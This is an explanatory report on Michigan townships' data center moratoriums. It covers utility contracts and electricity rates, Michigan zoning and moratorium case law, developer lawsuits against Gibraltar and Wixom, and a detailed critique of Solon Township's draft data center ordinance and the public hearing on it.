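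On October 1 the commission unanimously approved another set of DTE contracts, for Google's one-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township. They include the same 80 percent minimum as the Saline Township contracts but guarantee payments for 15 years instead of 10, according to Allnutt (2026), in *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*. Nessel asked the commission on October 30 to add stronger protections or reject the deal, according to Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval*.

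### Consumers Energy's terms in western and central Michigan

DTE supplies electricity to southeast Michigan, including Northville and Saline. Consumers Energy is the main utility around Cedar Springs and Grand Ledge, so it would probably supply a data center in Solon or Oneida Township. A township can have more than one utility, however, so the supplier would depend on the exact site. For example, Lansing's city-owned utility serves some of the city's suburbs, and the MPSC does not set its rates.

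In November 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) set general terms for Consumers Energy's largest new customers (*MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers*, 2025). These terms are stricter in two respects than the contract the commission approved for DTE six weeks later.

| | Consumers Energy's general terms | DTE's Saline Township contract |
|---|---|---|
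| Minimum length | 15 years | 19 years |
| Minimum payment | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Cost of leaving early | Minimum payments for the rest of the contract | Up to 10 years of minimum payments |
| Security | Collateral worth half the exit fee, by default | Parent company's guarantee, plus a letter of credit if its credit rating requires one |

The security matters most if a data center company fails, and the value of a guarantee from Oracle depends on Oracle's finances. The environmental groups say the commission rejected a parent company's guarantee as the standard security for Consumers Energy and required cash or a bank's letter of credit.

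The Consumers Energy terms apply to customers that need at least 100 megawatts, the same threshold that Solon's draft ordinance uses for a hyperscale data center. They also apply to a company with several sites if each needs at least 20 megawatts and together they need at least 100 megawatts. They would not cover a single 90-megawatt data center, although it would need more than three times the 28 megawatts needed by the biggest customer on the utility's general rate for large users.

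The terms also do not set how much a data center will pay for its power. The commission will decide that in later rate cases, after Consumers Energy files six studies of how to divide the costs. For each large customer, the utility must also show the commission that other customers are not subsidizing the service. Until the commission sets the rates, residents of Solon and Oneida cannot know whether a data center would raise or lower their bills.

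### The promised savings and the bills so far

DTE promises in its brochure that the Saline Township campus will contribute about $300 million a year toward the electric system, but that figure looks more like a peak than a typical year. According to the environmental groups' brief, DTE's own forecast had the benefit starting near zero in 2026, reaching almost $300 million in 2029 and then starting to fall.

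In April 2026, DTE Energy (2026) said that the Saline Township and Google contracts together would contribute nearly $9 billion through 2045. This total is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. The brochure's figure for Google is $1.7 billion, which would leave more than $7 billion for Saline Township, or about $380 million a year. DTE may have updated its estimates or counted the contributions differently.

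DTE also says data centers must pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need. The campus's landlord is paying $40 million up front toward the substation. DTE plans to recover the other $260 million from all its customers, and expects the campus's payments to more than offset it. That forecast may well prove correct, but customers would share the cost from the start.

Electricity rates are rising for other reasons. In February 2026 the MPSC allowed DTE to collect another $242.4 million a year, less than half of what it had requested. The increase added about $4.93 a month to a typical residential bill, according to Rajkovic's *MPSC Approves $242M Rate Hike for DTE* (2026).

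DTE asked for another $474.3 million in rate increases in April and said the request included no data center costs. Nessel wants the commission to cut the request by 71 percent (White, 2026, *AG Nessel asks MPSC to cut DTE's proposed $474 million rate hike*), which would leave about $138 million. DTE expects a decision in late February 2027.

After that, DTE does not plan to request another increase until at least 2028, if its first data center opens on schedule by the end of 2027 and regulators grant other approvals. The Saline Township contract weakens this promise because it lets the tenant delay reaching full power until December 2028.

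Michigan's average residential bill is below the regional average of $121.66 a month, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC releases annual report* (2026). Michigan households use less electricity than the national average, so their bills can be modest even when the price per kilowatt-hour is high.

DTE says its customers spent 60 percent less time without power in 2025 than in 2024, and that 2025 was its most reliable year in nearly two decades. The utility credits tree trimming and stronger equipment, though the weather also affects these figures.

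DTE did not expect the campus to start drawing power for its operations until January 2027, so none of this shows who is right about data centers. The first useful evidence will come from later rate cases, when the commission divides DTE's actual costs among its customers.

DTE also has a financial interest in growth, since a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds. It plans to invest $44 billion over five years, according to *DTE to sell non-utility business to fund grid upgrades, data center growth* (Allnutt, 2026). Even if data centers pay their full share, the rest of that spending could raise bills.

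### New gas plants and the clean energy law

A 2023 state law, Public Act 235, requires utilities to get 50 percent of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035. By 2040, all of it must come from clean sources, which include nuclear power as well as renewables. Because the targets are percentages, a large new customer increases the amount of renewable energy a utility needs.

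At constant full power, the Saline Township campus would use about 12 million megawatt-hours a year, so the 2035 target would require about 7 million megawatt-hours of additional renewable energy. DTE estimated that it might have to add 443 to 3,247 megawatts of solar power. Its savings forecast assumed about 1,800 megawatts, so the savings could shrink if DTE needs much more.

The batteries do not solve this problem because they only store electricity. DTE could also meet the annual targets while burning more gas to supply the campus at night.

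In September 2026 DTE proposed a 20-year plan that would roughly double its capacity to 33 gigawatts. The plan includes two gas plants totaling 2.1 gigawatts. Allnutt reported that environmental groups say DTE needs the gas plants mainly to meet 2.4 gigawatts of data center demand. DTE says the main reason is the retirement of its coal-fired Monroe plant, which will remove 3 gigawatts.

Both explanations are plausible, since either change could create a gap of about that size. The MPSC has ordered DTE to compare what it would need with and without the Saline Township campus, which should help settle the argument. DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, had already said that each additional one-gigawatt data center could require a new gas plant, according to Planet Detroit. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the brochure's claim that state law requires clean sources for any new generation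 that data centers need.

Consumers Energy also wants two new gas plants, and its plan allows for a new data center. The company says the plan complies with the 2023 law and relies mostly on wind, solar and batteries, according to Michigan Public's *Consumers Energy says it will nearly double electricity production* (2026).

Utility Dive reported that DTE has identified possible data center projects totaling 8.4 gigawatts, including the Saline Township campus. That is more than half of DTE's current capacity, though developers often drop projects or consider several sites for one data center.

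### What a township can control

A township can use zoning to limit a data center's size and decide where its substation, batteries and backup generators may go. It can also require written evidence that the utility can supply the site, and financial security to cover removing the buildings if the business fails.

The moratoriums do not protect residents from higher electricity bills. Only the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) can set an investor-owned utility's rates, minimum payments and exit fees, and only the legislature can change the clean energy targets. If Solon Township rejected a data center and Consumers Energy supplied it elsewhere in the utility's territory, Solon residents who are Consumers customers would still share in any savings or losses.

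The equipment can also be far from the data center. The first three battery projects for the Saline Township campus will be in Branch, Gratiot and Montcalm Counties, where the township has no authority over zoning.

A township worried about rates can ask to join a contested case at the Michigan Public Service Commission and question the utility's figures. No township could do this for the Saline Township contracts, because the commission approved them without a contested case.

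## What Michigan law lets a moratorium do

In most Michigan communities, a permanent ban on data centers would be hard to defend in court, while a short pause to write rules would probably survive. The law is less clear on how long a pause can last, whether a council can impose one by resolution, and what happens to a developer who has already applied.

### What a developer must prove to overturn a ban

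The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) restricts exclusionary zoning. A community may not totally prohibit a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, unless it has no appropriate location for the use or the use is unlawful. A developer generally has to win on all four points: total prohibition, need, location and lawfulness.

A prohibition is total only if it covers the whole community. A township that allows data centers in one industrial district can usually refuse them on farmland. But the effect of the rules matters more than their wording, so they may still amount to a total prohibition if the district, like Saline Township's, contains no land, or if no developer could meet the standards. In *Data Center Zoning Considerations*, the Grand Rapids lawyer Benjamin Anema (2026) warned township officials that extremely strict rules could count as exclusionary, although he had not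 yet seen this happen in Michigan.

Need is the most debatable point. It can exist in the community or in "the surrounding area within the state," and the act defines neither "need" nor the size of the area. A township could argue that a hyperscale data center mainly serves customers in other states. A developer could answer that local hospitals, universities and businesses depend on the same computers. DTE's list of possible projects shows what developers want to build, which may not be what the area needs.

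Northville and Saline could say they have no suitable location because a hyperscale campus would not fit. Oneida and Solon Townships have the room, so they would need other reasons why their farmland is unsuitable. Anema recommended pointing to the limits of local infrastructure, because "'rural character' and the master plan will not save you." Data centers are legal businesses, so their lawfulness is rarely in dispute.

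Saline Township settled Related Digital's exclusionary zoning claim, so no judge decided whether the area needed a data center.

A ban therefore establishes the first point for the developer, but a community can avoid this by allowing data centers somewhere under strict but achievable conditions. Anema favored using special land use approval for this, partly because voters cannot overturn such a decision by referendum. Communities can also require developers to pay into an escrow account for expert reviews, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan.

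The act has no exception for temporary bans, but a six-month pause while the planning commission drafts rules is very different from a total prohibition. If the board kept renewing the pause without writing any rules, the pause would be much harder to distinguish from a total prohibition.

### The legal basis for a pause and the limits on its length

No Michigan statute specifically authorizes development moratoriums. The law firm Dalton and Tomich, in *What Are Zoning Moratoriums?* (2026), says the authority comes from the zoning act's section on interim ordinances. Interim ordinances can last one year and be renewed by resolution for up to two more years, according to the act (Michigan Legislature, 2006).

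A community would be unwise to count on all three years, because the section is meant for places preparing their first zoning ordinance, and all four communities already have one. Anema is more cautious than Dalton and Tomich, and says only that courts have accepted moratoriums as a planning tool "in limited circumstances."

Michigan courts ask whether a zoning rule is reasonable. Under *Kyser v. Kasson Township*, a 2010 state Supreme Court decision, they presume an ordinance is valid unless a challenger shows that it is arbitrary or serves no reasonable governmental interest. Whether a moratorium is reasonable depends largely on how long the community really needs to study the subject and write rules. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities, told Michigan Public that six months to a year could be a "pretty tight timeline" for that work, and that courts have generally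 accepted pauses of this length.

Evidence that a local government is working steadily on new rules helps justify a moratorium. Wixom's planning commission, for example, discussed data center rules at seven meetings between December 2025 and June 2026 and then held a public hearing, according to the city's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* (2026). Anema also recommends written findings that explain why the pause is necessary.

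A landowner could argue instead that a moratorium takes property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. A regional agency had stopped landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months. The Court rejected the owners' argument that any such halt, however short, was automatically a taking. It said judges should weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, but added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

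The 12-month pauses in Northville and Saline stay just within that period. They are also much milder than the Lake Tahoe moratorium, because they block only one kind of development. A farmer in Solon Township could still grow crops, sell the land or build anything else the zoning allowed. A takings claim against any of the four communities would therefore be weak.

### Whether a council can act by resolution

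An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution usually records a decision or directs officials to do something. To amend a zoning ordinance, a community must publish notice at least 15 days before a planning commission hearing. The commission then makes a recommendation, the elected body votes, and the community publishes notice of the result. In a township, residents have seven days after publication to announce that they will seek a referendum. This process takes weeks, whereas a council can pass a resolution in one evening, which matters if a developer might apply soon.

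A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this shortcut in March 2018, in *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township*. A wind company had applied to build 19 turbines in the township. In November 2016, voters elected four new board members, all of whom, according to the company, belonged to a group that opposed the project. Two days after they took office, the board adopted a 12-month moratorium by resolution, and the planning commission stopped considering the application.

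Judge Thomas Ludington declared the moratorium void for two reasons. First, it restricted land use, even if only temporarily, so it was a form of zoning and the township had to follow the zoning act's procedures. Second, under Michigan law, only another ordinance can suspend an ordinance.

The Michigan Court of Appeals had reached a different result in 2009, when it upheld a resolution that delayed new development and rezoning applications in part of Orion Township (*Dan & Jan Clark, LLC v. Charter Township of Orion*). The court emphasized that the pause was short and that applicants could request a waiver. Ludington thought Ellington's moratorium differed on both counts. He also criticized the Orion decision for not directly considering the rule that only an ordinance can suspend an ordinance.

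| Moratorium by resolution | Length | Waiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion Township | 300 days, including an extension | Yes | Upheld in 2009 |
| Ellington Township | More than 15 months by the time of the ruling | No | Void in 2018 |
| Wixom | 6 months | Yes | Lawsuit filed in August 2026 |
| City of Saline | 12 months | None reported | No known lawsuit |

Neither ruling binds Michigan's courts. Ludington was predicting what the state Supreme Court would do, and the Orion decision is unpublished, so it does not set a precedent. But Ludington's opinion is more thorough and relies on several published Michigan cases, so a city with a long moratorium should take it seriously.

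The company said in its complaint that Michael Homier, an attorney at Foster Swift, had drafted Ellington's moratorium. Homier now advises communities on data centers and told Michigan Public that it is perfectly reasonable to use a moratorium to develop new rules. The ruling does not contradict this, since both sides agreed that townships may adopt moratoriums and disagreed about how they must do it.

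### Saline's resolution and the proposed repair

Saline's moratorium has the same weakness as Ellington's, because the council adopted it by resolution and it lasts longer than Orion's. The city has two good answers. No application was pending, so the city was not trying to defeat a particular project. Its zoning ordinance also had nothing directly about data centers, whereas Ellington's set out how officials should handle wind projects. Saline could therefore argue that its resolution did not suspend any part of the ordinance.

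That argument would be weaker if a company asked for a rezoning or applied under an existing category, such as light industry. The city would normally have to process the application, and the resolution would be its only reason for refusing.

Solon Township may have a similar problem, since its minutes record only a motion and a vote. The moratorium's six-month length is easier to defend. Northville is better protected if its measure is an ordinance and the city followed the zoning act's procedures.

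In May 2026, Saline's planning commission discussed firmer moratorium language. If the council used it to add a moratorium procedure to the zoning ordinance, after the required notice and hearing, a later resolution could carry out the ordinance instead of suspending it. This would not automatically repair the January resolution, which the council could fix more directly by readopting the moratorium as a zoning amendment.

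Two other townships' ordinances could serve as models. Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratirum Ordinance*, an article of its zoning ordinance, imposes a six-month pause that the board can extend by resolution. Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lasts a year and allows a landowner to seek a waiver if the board extends it. Marengo's clerk certified that the board had followed the required procedures, but the document does not mention a planning commission hearing. If none was held, Ludington's first objection would still apply, even though the measure is called an ordinance.

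### Applications filed before the pause

Van Buren Township, west of Detroit, decided that it could not safely pause a project already under review. The developer Panattoni had submitted a site plan for what became Google's data center, on land zoned to allow "High Tech, Data Processing, and Computer Centers" by right. State law requires a community to approve a site plan that meets all applicable rules.

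When residents asked about a moratorium, Van Buren Township, whose staff had consulted an attorney, answered that it could not adopt one without "significant potential for liability." *Project Cannoli Data Center Question Responses from the December 16, 2025 Meeting* explains that submitting a plan locks in the rules in force on that date. Officials approved plans for the Google data center campus in October 2026 (Molina, 2026, *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus*).

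Michigan's court decisions are less favorable to developers than this advice suggests. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929) and *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984), the courts based a vested right, meaning a right to finish a project under the old rules, on a building permit and substantial construction. Buying land and paying for plans are generally not enough. By that test, Panattoni's site plan did not give it a vested right.

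The township still had good reason to worry about a lawsuit. Michigan courts can refuse to apply a new zoning rule that a community adopted in bad faith, and a moratorium passed soon after an unpopular application could look like an attempt to block it. A judge might also find the moratorium itself invalid, as Ludington did.

A developer who wins on that ground may only get its application reviewed. Ludington ruled that Ellington could not use the moratorium to ignore the wind company's application, but he neither ordered the township to approve it nor set a deadline. The wind project needed special land use approval, which gave officials some discretion. A developer with a by-right project, like Panattoni's, would gain more because the township would have to approve a plan that met the rules.

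Projects with permits and substantial construction are much safer from a later moratorium. An approved project that has not started building has weaker protection under the vested rights cases, but communities often exempt such projects anyway, as Saline did.

### Development agreements and state universities

Genoa Township, in Livingston County, adopted a six-month moratorium on February 2, 2026, with an option to extend it for another six. The township had no data center applications, but an existing development agreement for the South Latson area listed data centers as a permitted use. The township's lawyers advised that applying the moratorium there would violate state law, according to *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township* (Mathews, 2026).

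The agreement allows a data center building of 200,000 square feet. A larger one would need special land use approval and proof of adequate water and electricity. Even the smaller building would need a site plan, so Genoa still has some control.

The advice was sensible, because a township that breaks an agreement risks a contract claim as well as a zoning dispute. Michigan News Source reported that a federal judge ordered Green Charter Township to comply with its development agreement with Gotion, the manufacturer behind a proposed battery parts factory near Big Rapids. The order was a preliminary injunction, not a final decision in the case.

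The University of Michigan's computing center in Ypsilanti Township is also exempt from zoning moratoriums. In August 2026 the township tried to slow the project by pausing major electrical infrastructure for six months, according to *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* (Gault, 2026). LeClaire (2026) reported in *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* that the township wanted time to see whether its land-use rules could handle a project of this size.

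The township probably has more authority over a utility's substation than over a university building. But state law lets the Michigan Public Service Commission override local zoning for some major transmission lines, so this pause could fail too.

### The lawsuits against Gibraltar and Wixom

No Michigan court appears to have ruled on whether a data center moratorium is valid as of early December 2026. Developers filed two challenges in federal court in August.

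In Gibraltar, a small city south of Detroit, the developer Raeden wants to put a 100-megawatt data center on a former steel plant site. Raeden applied in February, and the city council adopted a one-year moratorium on March 9. A city fact sheet said the zoning permitted a data center, according to Planet Detroit. Raeden and the landowner, Cal Realty, claim the moratorium was "adopted specifically to suspend or defeat review" of their application, as quoted in Oladimeji (2026), *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*.

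Raeden's president, Jason Green, said the company wanted Gibraltar to apply its existing code and was not trying to avoid review, according to WXYZ's *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* (2026).

Brian Connolly, who researches real estate at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that moratoriums on new land uses tend to survive in court, though communities can run into legal trouble if they extend them indefinitely. He suspected that Raeden sued partly to get the city to negotiate. He also said local governments naturally wait to adopt a moratorium until a project seems likely. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but Raeden has a stronger case than a developer who applied after the pause began.

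Wixom Industrial One proposed three data center buildings on its 54-acre industrial site in Wixom. In July, the city council refused to exempt the project from its moratorium, and the company sued on August 7 under the state zoning act. It accuses the city of using the company's rough site plan to write rules that would effectively prevent any data center, according to Rajkovic (2026), in *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*.

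In November 2025, four months before the moratorium, Wixom asked its planning commission to study data centers, which supports its claim that it wanted to regulate them. The June draft of its rules would allow data centers as special land uses in three districts. If those rules are workable, they would be a strong defense against an exclusionary zoning claim. But the council adopted the moratorium by resolution, so the moratorium is open to the objections that defeated Ellington's. The city could avoid a ruling on those objections by finishing its rules and ending the moratorium.

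A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a similar lawsuit, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest the moratorium affected, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer may be able to file again, and the decision does not bind Michigan judges. Raeden could also have trouble with any claim that requires a property interest, because Michigan's vested rights cases give little protection to a company that has only filed a plan.

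## What the four communities did with the time

Solon Township had written five drafts of an ordinance by May 2026. It held a public hearing on the fifth draft in June and sent it back for more work. In July the board extended the township's moratorium, which would otherwise have lapsed in August. Oneida Township also had a draft, while Northville and Saline gave themselves until January 2027.

| Community | When the moratorium ends | Work on new rules |
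|---|---|---|
| Northville | About January 6, 2027 | Staff review, then the planning commission and council |
| City of Saline | January 12, 2027, unless the council changes the date | Planning commission considered firmer moratorium language in May 2026 |
| Oneida Township | About July 13, 2026, unless the board extended it | Planning commission had a draft by March 2026 |
| Solon Township | About February 9, 2027, after an extension | Fifth draft went back to a subcommittee on June 24, 2026 |

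### Northville, Saline and Oneida

To have new rules in force when their moratoriums end, Northville and Saline would need to publish the 15-day notice of a planning commission hearing by mid-December. Otherwise they would have to extend the moratoriums or accept applications under the old rules.

The council of neighboring South Lyon had planned a six-month moratorium but doubled it to match Northville's 12 months (Rajkovic, 2026, *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications*). South Lyon's mayor, Stephen Kennedy, said the city was not excluding data centers but would be able to dictate their size. Northville could also limit their size, which suits a compact city better than a ban.

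Oneida had less time, since the March draft left about four months for a hearing and the votes. It is unclear whether the board adopted an ordinance, extended the moratorium or let it lapse. If the moratorium lapsed without new rules, a developer could now apply under the old ordinance.

If Oneida's rules follow its supervisor's wishes, they will put data centers on industrial land, as Solon's draft does.

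### How Solon reached a fifth draft

A subcommittee of Solon's planning commission did most of the drafting. Mark Hoskins, who serves on the commission and the township board, said in May that the subcommittee had met five times in the past month. He said residents' suggestions had changed the draft drastically, according to Solon Township's minutes.

Residents had trouble keeping up with the drafts. When the commission scheduled the hearing on May 27, the township's website still had the third draft. The chair, Rick Sevey, promised that the fifth draft would be online by the next day, which left residents almost four weeks to read 20 pages of zoning law. Retired residents who had volunteered to help were frustrated that nobody had answered them.

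Hoskins said the commission had to continue despite the opposition because he did not want the state to make the decisions. Supervisor Robert Ellick had recently visited New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon has a large data center campus, and described the advantages and disadvantages for communities.

The township was also behind on updating its master plan. Commission member Hal Babcock said the update had "fallen to the wayside," and Hoskins agreed that the maps of residential and agricultural areas needed work. The overdue update helps justify a longer pause. Christopher Patterson, the municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that studying a new use takes time when a community is revising its master plan and ordinance together.

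### What Draft 5 would allow

Solon Township's Draft 5 would open one zoning district, Light Industrial, to data centers. The type of approval depends on the size and purpose.

| Type | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Accessory: up to 5 MW, supporting a business on the same lot | Site plan |
| Small-scale: less than 5 MW and under 20,000 square feet | Site plan |
| Medium-scale: 5 to 99 MW | Special land use |
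| Hyperscale: 100 MW or more | Special land use |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Site plan if accessory or small-scale; larger mines prohibited |

Cryptocurrency mines could operate only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays unless the planning commission allowed more hours, and they could not operate in shipping containers. Mines usually run around the clock, so few companies would want to open one under these rules.

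The planning commission's seven appointed members would decide on special land use applications. They could approve a hyperscale data center without a vote by the elected board if the land already had the right zoning.

A resident said that 110 acres of the site near US-131 are in the light industrial district. If so, a hyperscale data center could fit there, depending on the shape of the land, without the elected board voting on a rezoning. The draft requires only 40 acres for a medium-scale or hyperscale data center. At the density of the Saline Township campus, 100 megawatts of computers would fit in about 118,000 square feet of floor space, or less than three acres.

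The size classes also have gaps. A 4-megawatt data center of 25,000 square feet is too big to be small-scale and uses too little power to be medium-scale. One that needs 99.5 megawatts falls between medium-scale and hyperscale. The township could easily fix both gaps and several wrong cross-references, but a developer's lawyers would look for such mistakes.

### The main limits, and which ones are flexible

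These are the main rules for medium-scale and hyperscale data centers.

| Subject | Rule | Can the planning commission relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | At most 45 dBA at any property line | Yes, and it can tighten it |
| Distance from property lines | 500 feet from land in residential districts, 250 feet from other land | Only for guard stations, fences and accessory buildings |
| Cooling with water | Closed-loop or recycled water | No |
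| Open evaporative cooling towers | Prohibited | Yes |
| Water and sewer | Public systems | Yes, if the data center uses little water |
| Building height | 40 feet | Yes |
| Share of the lot under buildings | 40 percent | Yes |
| All data centers and mines in the township | 800 acres in total | No |
| Security for removal | 125 percent of the estimated cost | No |
| Liability insurance | $50 million per incident, $100 million in total | No |

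The noise limit applies to the loudest moment, not to an average, and is 10 decibels below the limit in Saline Township's consent judgment. A bank of fans that produces 65 dBA at 100 feet would produce about 57 dBA at 250 feet and exceed the limit even at 500 feet, so distance alone would not be enough.

The draft also requires cooling equipment and generators to be housed inside a building. Equipment that releases heat outdoors needs a lot of moving air, so developers would often ask for an exception. The commission can grant one if full enclosure is not mechanically feasible, but must then require a wall or similar barrier. Large data centers must also have an earth mound, normally 15 feet high, planted with evergreens.

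Enforcement could be difficult near US-131, where traffic may already be louder than 45 dBA, because the township would have to separate the data center's noise from the highway's. The draft lets the commission specify a measurement method but does not provide one.

The setbacks depend on what counts as a residential district, which the draft does not define. Most of the land developers considered is zoned agricultural/residential. If that counts as a residential district, a neighboring farmhouse gets the 500-foot setback; otherwise, the building could stand 250 feet from the farm's property line. The rest of the zoning ordinance may settle this, but the new section should do so explicitly.

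### Water and cooling

The draft's definition of closed-loop cooling covers the sealed fluid that carries heat away from the computers but not how the heat must leave the building, so a sealed loop could pass its heat to a separate system that evaporates water. The ban on open cooling towers mostly closes this gap for larger data centers, unless the commission grants an exception, but it does not apply to small-scale data centers. The draft also does not define "recycled water system", so the term could include systems that evaporate treated wastewater.

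A developer proposing a medium-scale or hyperscale data center would have to pay for a water study by an outside expert whom the township accepts. The study must include:

- The expected water use in normal operation and at the peak.
- Every well, river, stream and lake within a mile.
- How much groundwater the site could supply over the long term.
- The likely effects on the amount and quality of water in nearby wells.
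- Tests of existing wells for PFAS and other toxic substances, where the owners agree.

These requirements would answer many of the questions residents asked before anyone had proposed a project. The study would also give well owners a record of their water quality before construction. After construction, the township could require reports on water use up to 12 times a year, but the draft has no general requirement to keep monitoring neighbors' wells.

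### Money, removal and an impossible proof

Developers would pay for the township's reviews and inspections through escrow accounts. If a data center stopped operating for a year, the township would treat it as abandoned, and the owner would have another year to remove it and restore the land. After that, the township could do the work at the owner's expense.

For the two larger classes, the developer would have to guarantee the money with a bond, letter of credit or escrow payment. If removal and related costs came to $20 million, the guarantee would have to be $25 million. It would have to be irrevocable for at least 30 years, and the township and the owner would review the amount every two years. The reviews make this better protection than a fixed sum, because costs could rise a lot over the life of a data center.

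The applicant must prove that the data center will not increase electricity costs for township residents, a requirement that may be too strict to survive in court. The Michigan Public Service Commission sets Consumers Energy's rates in later rate cases, so a developer could offer a forecast but probably not proof. A standard that nobody can meet could count as exclusionary zoning. The township could instead require evidence that the developer has accepted the utility's terms for large customers.

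The penalties include daily fines of 10 percent of the data center's daily revenue. The draft limits penalties to what the law permits, so these fines are a useful threat only if a court agrees that a township can impose them. The power to close a data center that breaks the rules is probably the stronger deterrent.

### The June 24 hearing

Officials had said beforehand that they would not make a decision that night (Curtis, 2026, *Solon Township data center zoning up for discussion at meeting tonight*). The minutes list 40 speakers, none of whom supported a data center. *'We don't want it'* (Yatooma, 2026) described the meeting as heated.

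At least 15 speakers wanted a longer moratorium. One calculated that 440 days had passed from when The Right Place approached Cedar Springs to the first newspaper story, and said the pause should last at least as long. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the legal argument was weak because a court would ask how much time the township needed to write its rules.

Others wanted the township to wait for bills in the state legislature on data centers' water use, power and public hearings. One man suggested renewing the moratorium every six months until lawmakers finished. That would be risky because the township doesn't control the legislature's schedule.

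Several people asked for better experts. Linda Blanchard, whose family's roofing company borders the site, expected a road to the data center to cross the company's property. She asked residents to stop blaming officials and called for more specialized consultants and attorneys. Her brother said the commissioners were reasonable people who did not know how to defeat a data center. Two other speakers wanted a second legal opinion. Another speaker alleged that the township's attorney had invested in The Right Place, but the minutes include no evidence for this.

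The goal of defeating every data center conflicts with the commission's legal position. Joe Berlin, the retired engineer, acknowledged this, saying the township could not simply say no but could set very high standards. He thought the subcommittee had done a very good job with few examples to follow, and he wanted a stronger environmental review that might take six months to prepare.

### The objections compared with the text

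A resident who used AI to review the draft objected that officials could override too many of its restrictions. He was right that the commission could relax many limits, including those on noise, height and evaporative cooling. Some discretion is useful because sites differ, and the commission could also use it to make the rules stricter. But the draft often requires only that the circumstances "justify" an exception. Specific tests would protect residents better and make it harder for a rejected developer to claim unfair treatment.

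The draft does mention low-frequency noise, although the same resident said it did not. It lets the commission lower the 45 dBA limit for a steady hum or other low-frequency sound. But it sets no separate limit for such noise, and the studies it requires report sound in dBA, which can miss a hum.

Two women complained, correctly, that the draft set no numerical limit on water use. Another feared that a data center could drill wells if Cedar Springs refused to supply it with water. The draft prohibits private wells for general cooling at the larger data centers, but the commission could approve another water source for one that used little water. A closed-loop data center might therefore get a well for restrooms and other minor uses.

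Doug Schultz of the Rogue River Watershed Partners asked for three protections that the draft lacks: buildings at least 200 feet from streams, 50 feet of vegetation on each bank, and drainage that lets stormwater soak into the ground before it reaches a stream. The township could add these rules without excluding data centers.

The 800-acre limit drew some of the sharpest criticism. One man said the family selling much of the site owns only 572 acres in Solon, in which case the limit would not restrict a project on that land. Katie Valtchev proposed 200 acres, which she said was the township's limit for solar projects, and warned that solar developers might sue over the difference.

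Land outside the light industrial district would still need rezoning, so the limit would not give anyone permission to build on 800 acres. But residents were understandably suspicious because the limit was close to the reported size of the site. The draft does not explain how the subcommittee chose the number.

Other speakers worried about land prices. A young farmer said data centers could pay two or three times the usual price and push people like him out of farming. A real estate agent said she was already steering buyers away from homes within two miles of the site. If other agents do the same, some owners could have trouble selling their homes even before anyone applies to build a data center.

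### Is 5 megawatts twice the demand of every home in Solon?

One speaker said that a 5-megawatt data center would use twice as much electricity as all the homes in Solon Township. The estimate is reasonable, because the township had about 6,000 residents at the 2010 census and has probably grown since, which suggests 2,000 to 2,500 homes.

The average Michigan home uses roughly 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 0.9 kilowatts on average. WKAR's comparison of the Saline Township campus to 1.1 million homes implies a higher average, about 1.27 kilowatts per home.

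| Average demand per home | 2,000 homes | 2,500 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 kW | 1.8 MW | 2.3 MW |
| 1.27 kW | 2.5 MW | 3.2 MW |

A data center running constantly at 5 megawatts would use about 1.6 to 2.8 times as much electricity as all of Solon's homes. The difference is smaller on a hot evening, when air conditioners might push the homes' combined demand close to 5 megawatts.

The speaker exaggerated when he said small-scale data centers would get "zero local oversight." They would still need site plan approval, an acoustic study and outside assessments of their environmental and community effects. The noise limit, setbacks and closed-loop rule would also apply. But he was right that there would be no special land use hearing, and the township would have to approve any plan that met the written standards.

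### Could a developer build several small data centers side by side?

The same speaker warned that a developer could avoid special land use approval by connecting a row of small-scale data centers. Draft 5 has no clause that counts neighboring data centers together. The 20,000-square-foot limit applies to each one, so it would force the developer to use more buildings but would not cap their number. It would not limit their electricity use much either, since 5 megawatts of computers would need only about 6,000 square feet at the density of the Saline Township campus.

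The setbacks are a bigger obstacle if each building has its own lot. A square, single-story building of 20,000 square feet is about 141 feet on a side. With a 250-foot setback on every side, it would need a lot about 640 feet across, or 9.4 acres. The 110 acres of light industrial land could hold at most 11 of these, with a combined demand of just under 55 megawatts. Smaller buildings would allow a few more, but roads and nearby homes would reduce the number.

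Reaching 100 megawatts this way would take at least 21 buildings and almost 200 acres. The developer would then need a rezoning, which would give the elected board a vote.

Putting several buildings on one lot would save land, because the setbacks apply only at the lot lines. The township could argue that buildings with the same operator and power supply count as one data center. A developer might answer that each had a different owner or tenant. The text does not clearly settle the dispute.

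The loophole is therefore real, though it would help a medium-sized project more than a hyperscale campus. A developer who used it would avoid the public hearing, the detailed water study, the 125 percent security and the insurance requirement. The township could close it by counting the combined power of all data centers that share an owner, operator or electrical connection. Consumers Energy's terms for large customers already combine some sites that belong to the same company.

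### The July extension and what followed

After the hearing, Sevey moved to send Draft 5 back to the subcommittee and have it ready for July 22. The vote was unanimous, according to Solon Township's minutes. He also promised to look into extending the moratorium, and during the final comments someone suggested doing this in July instead of August.

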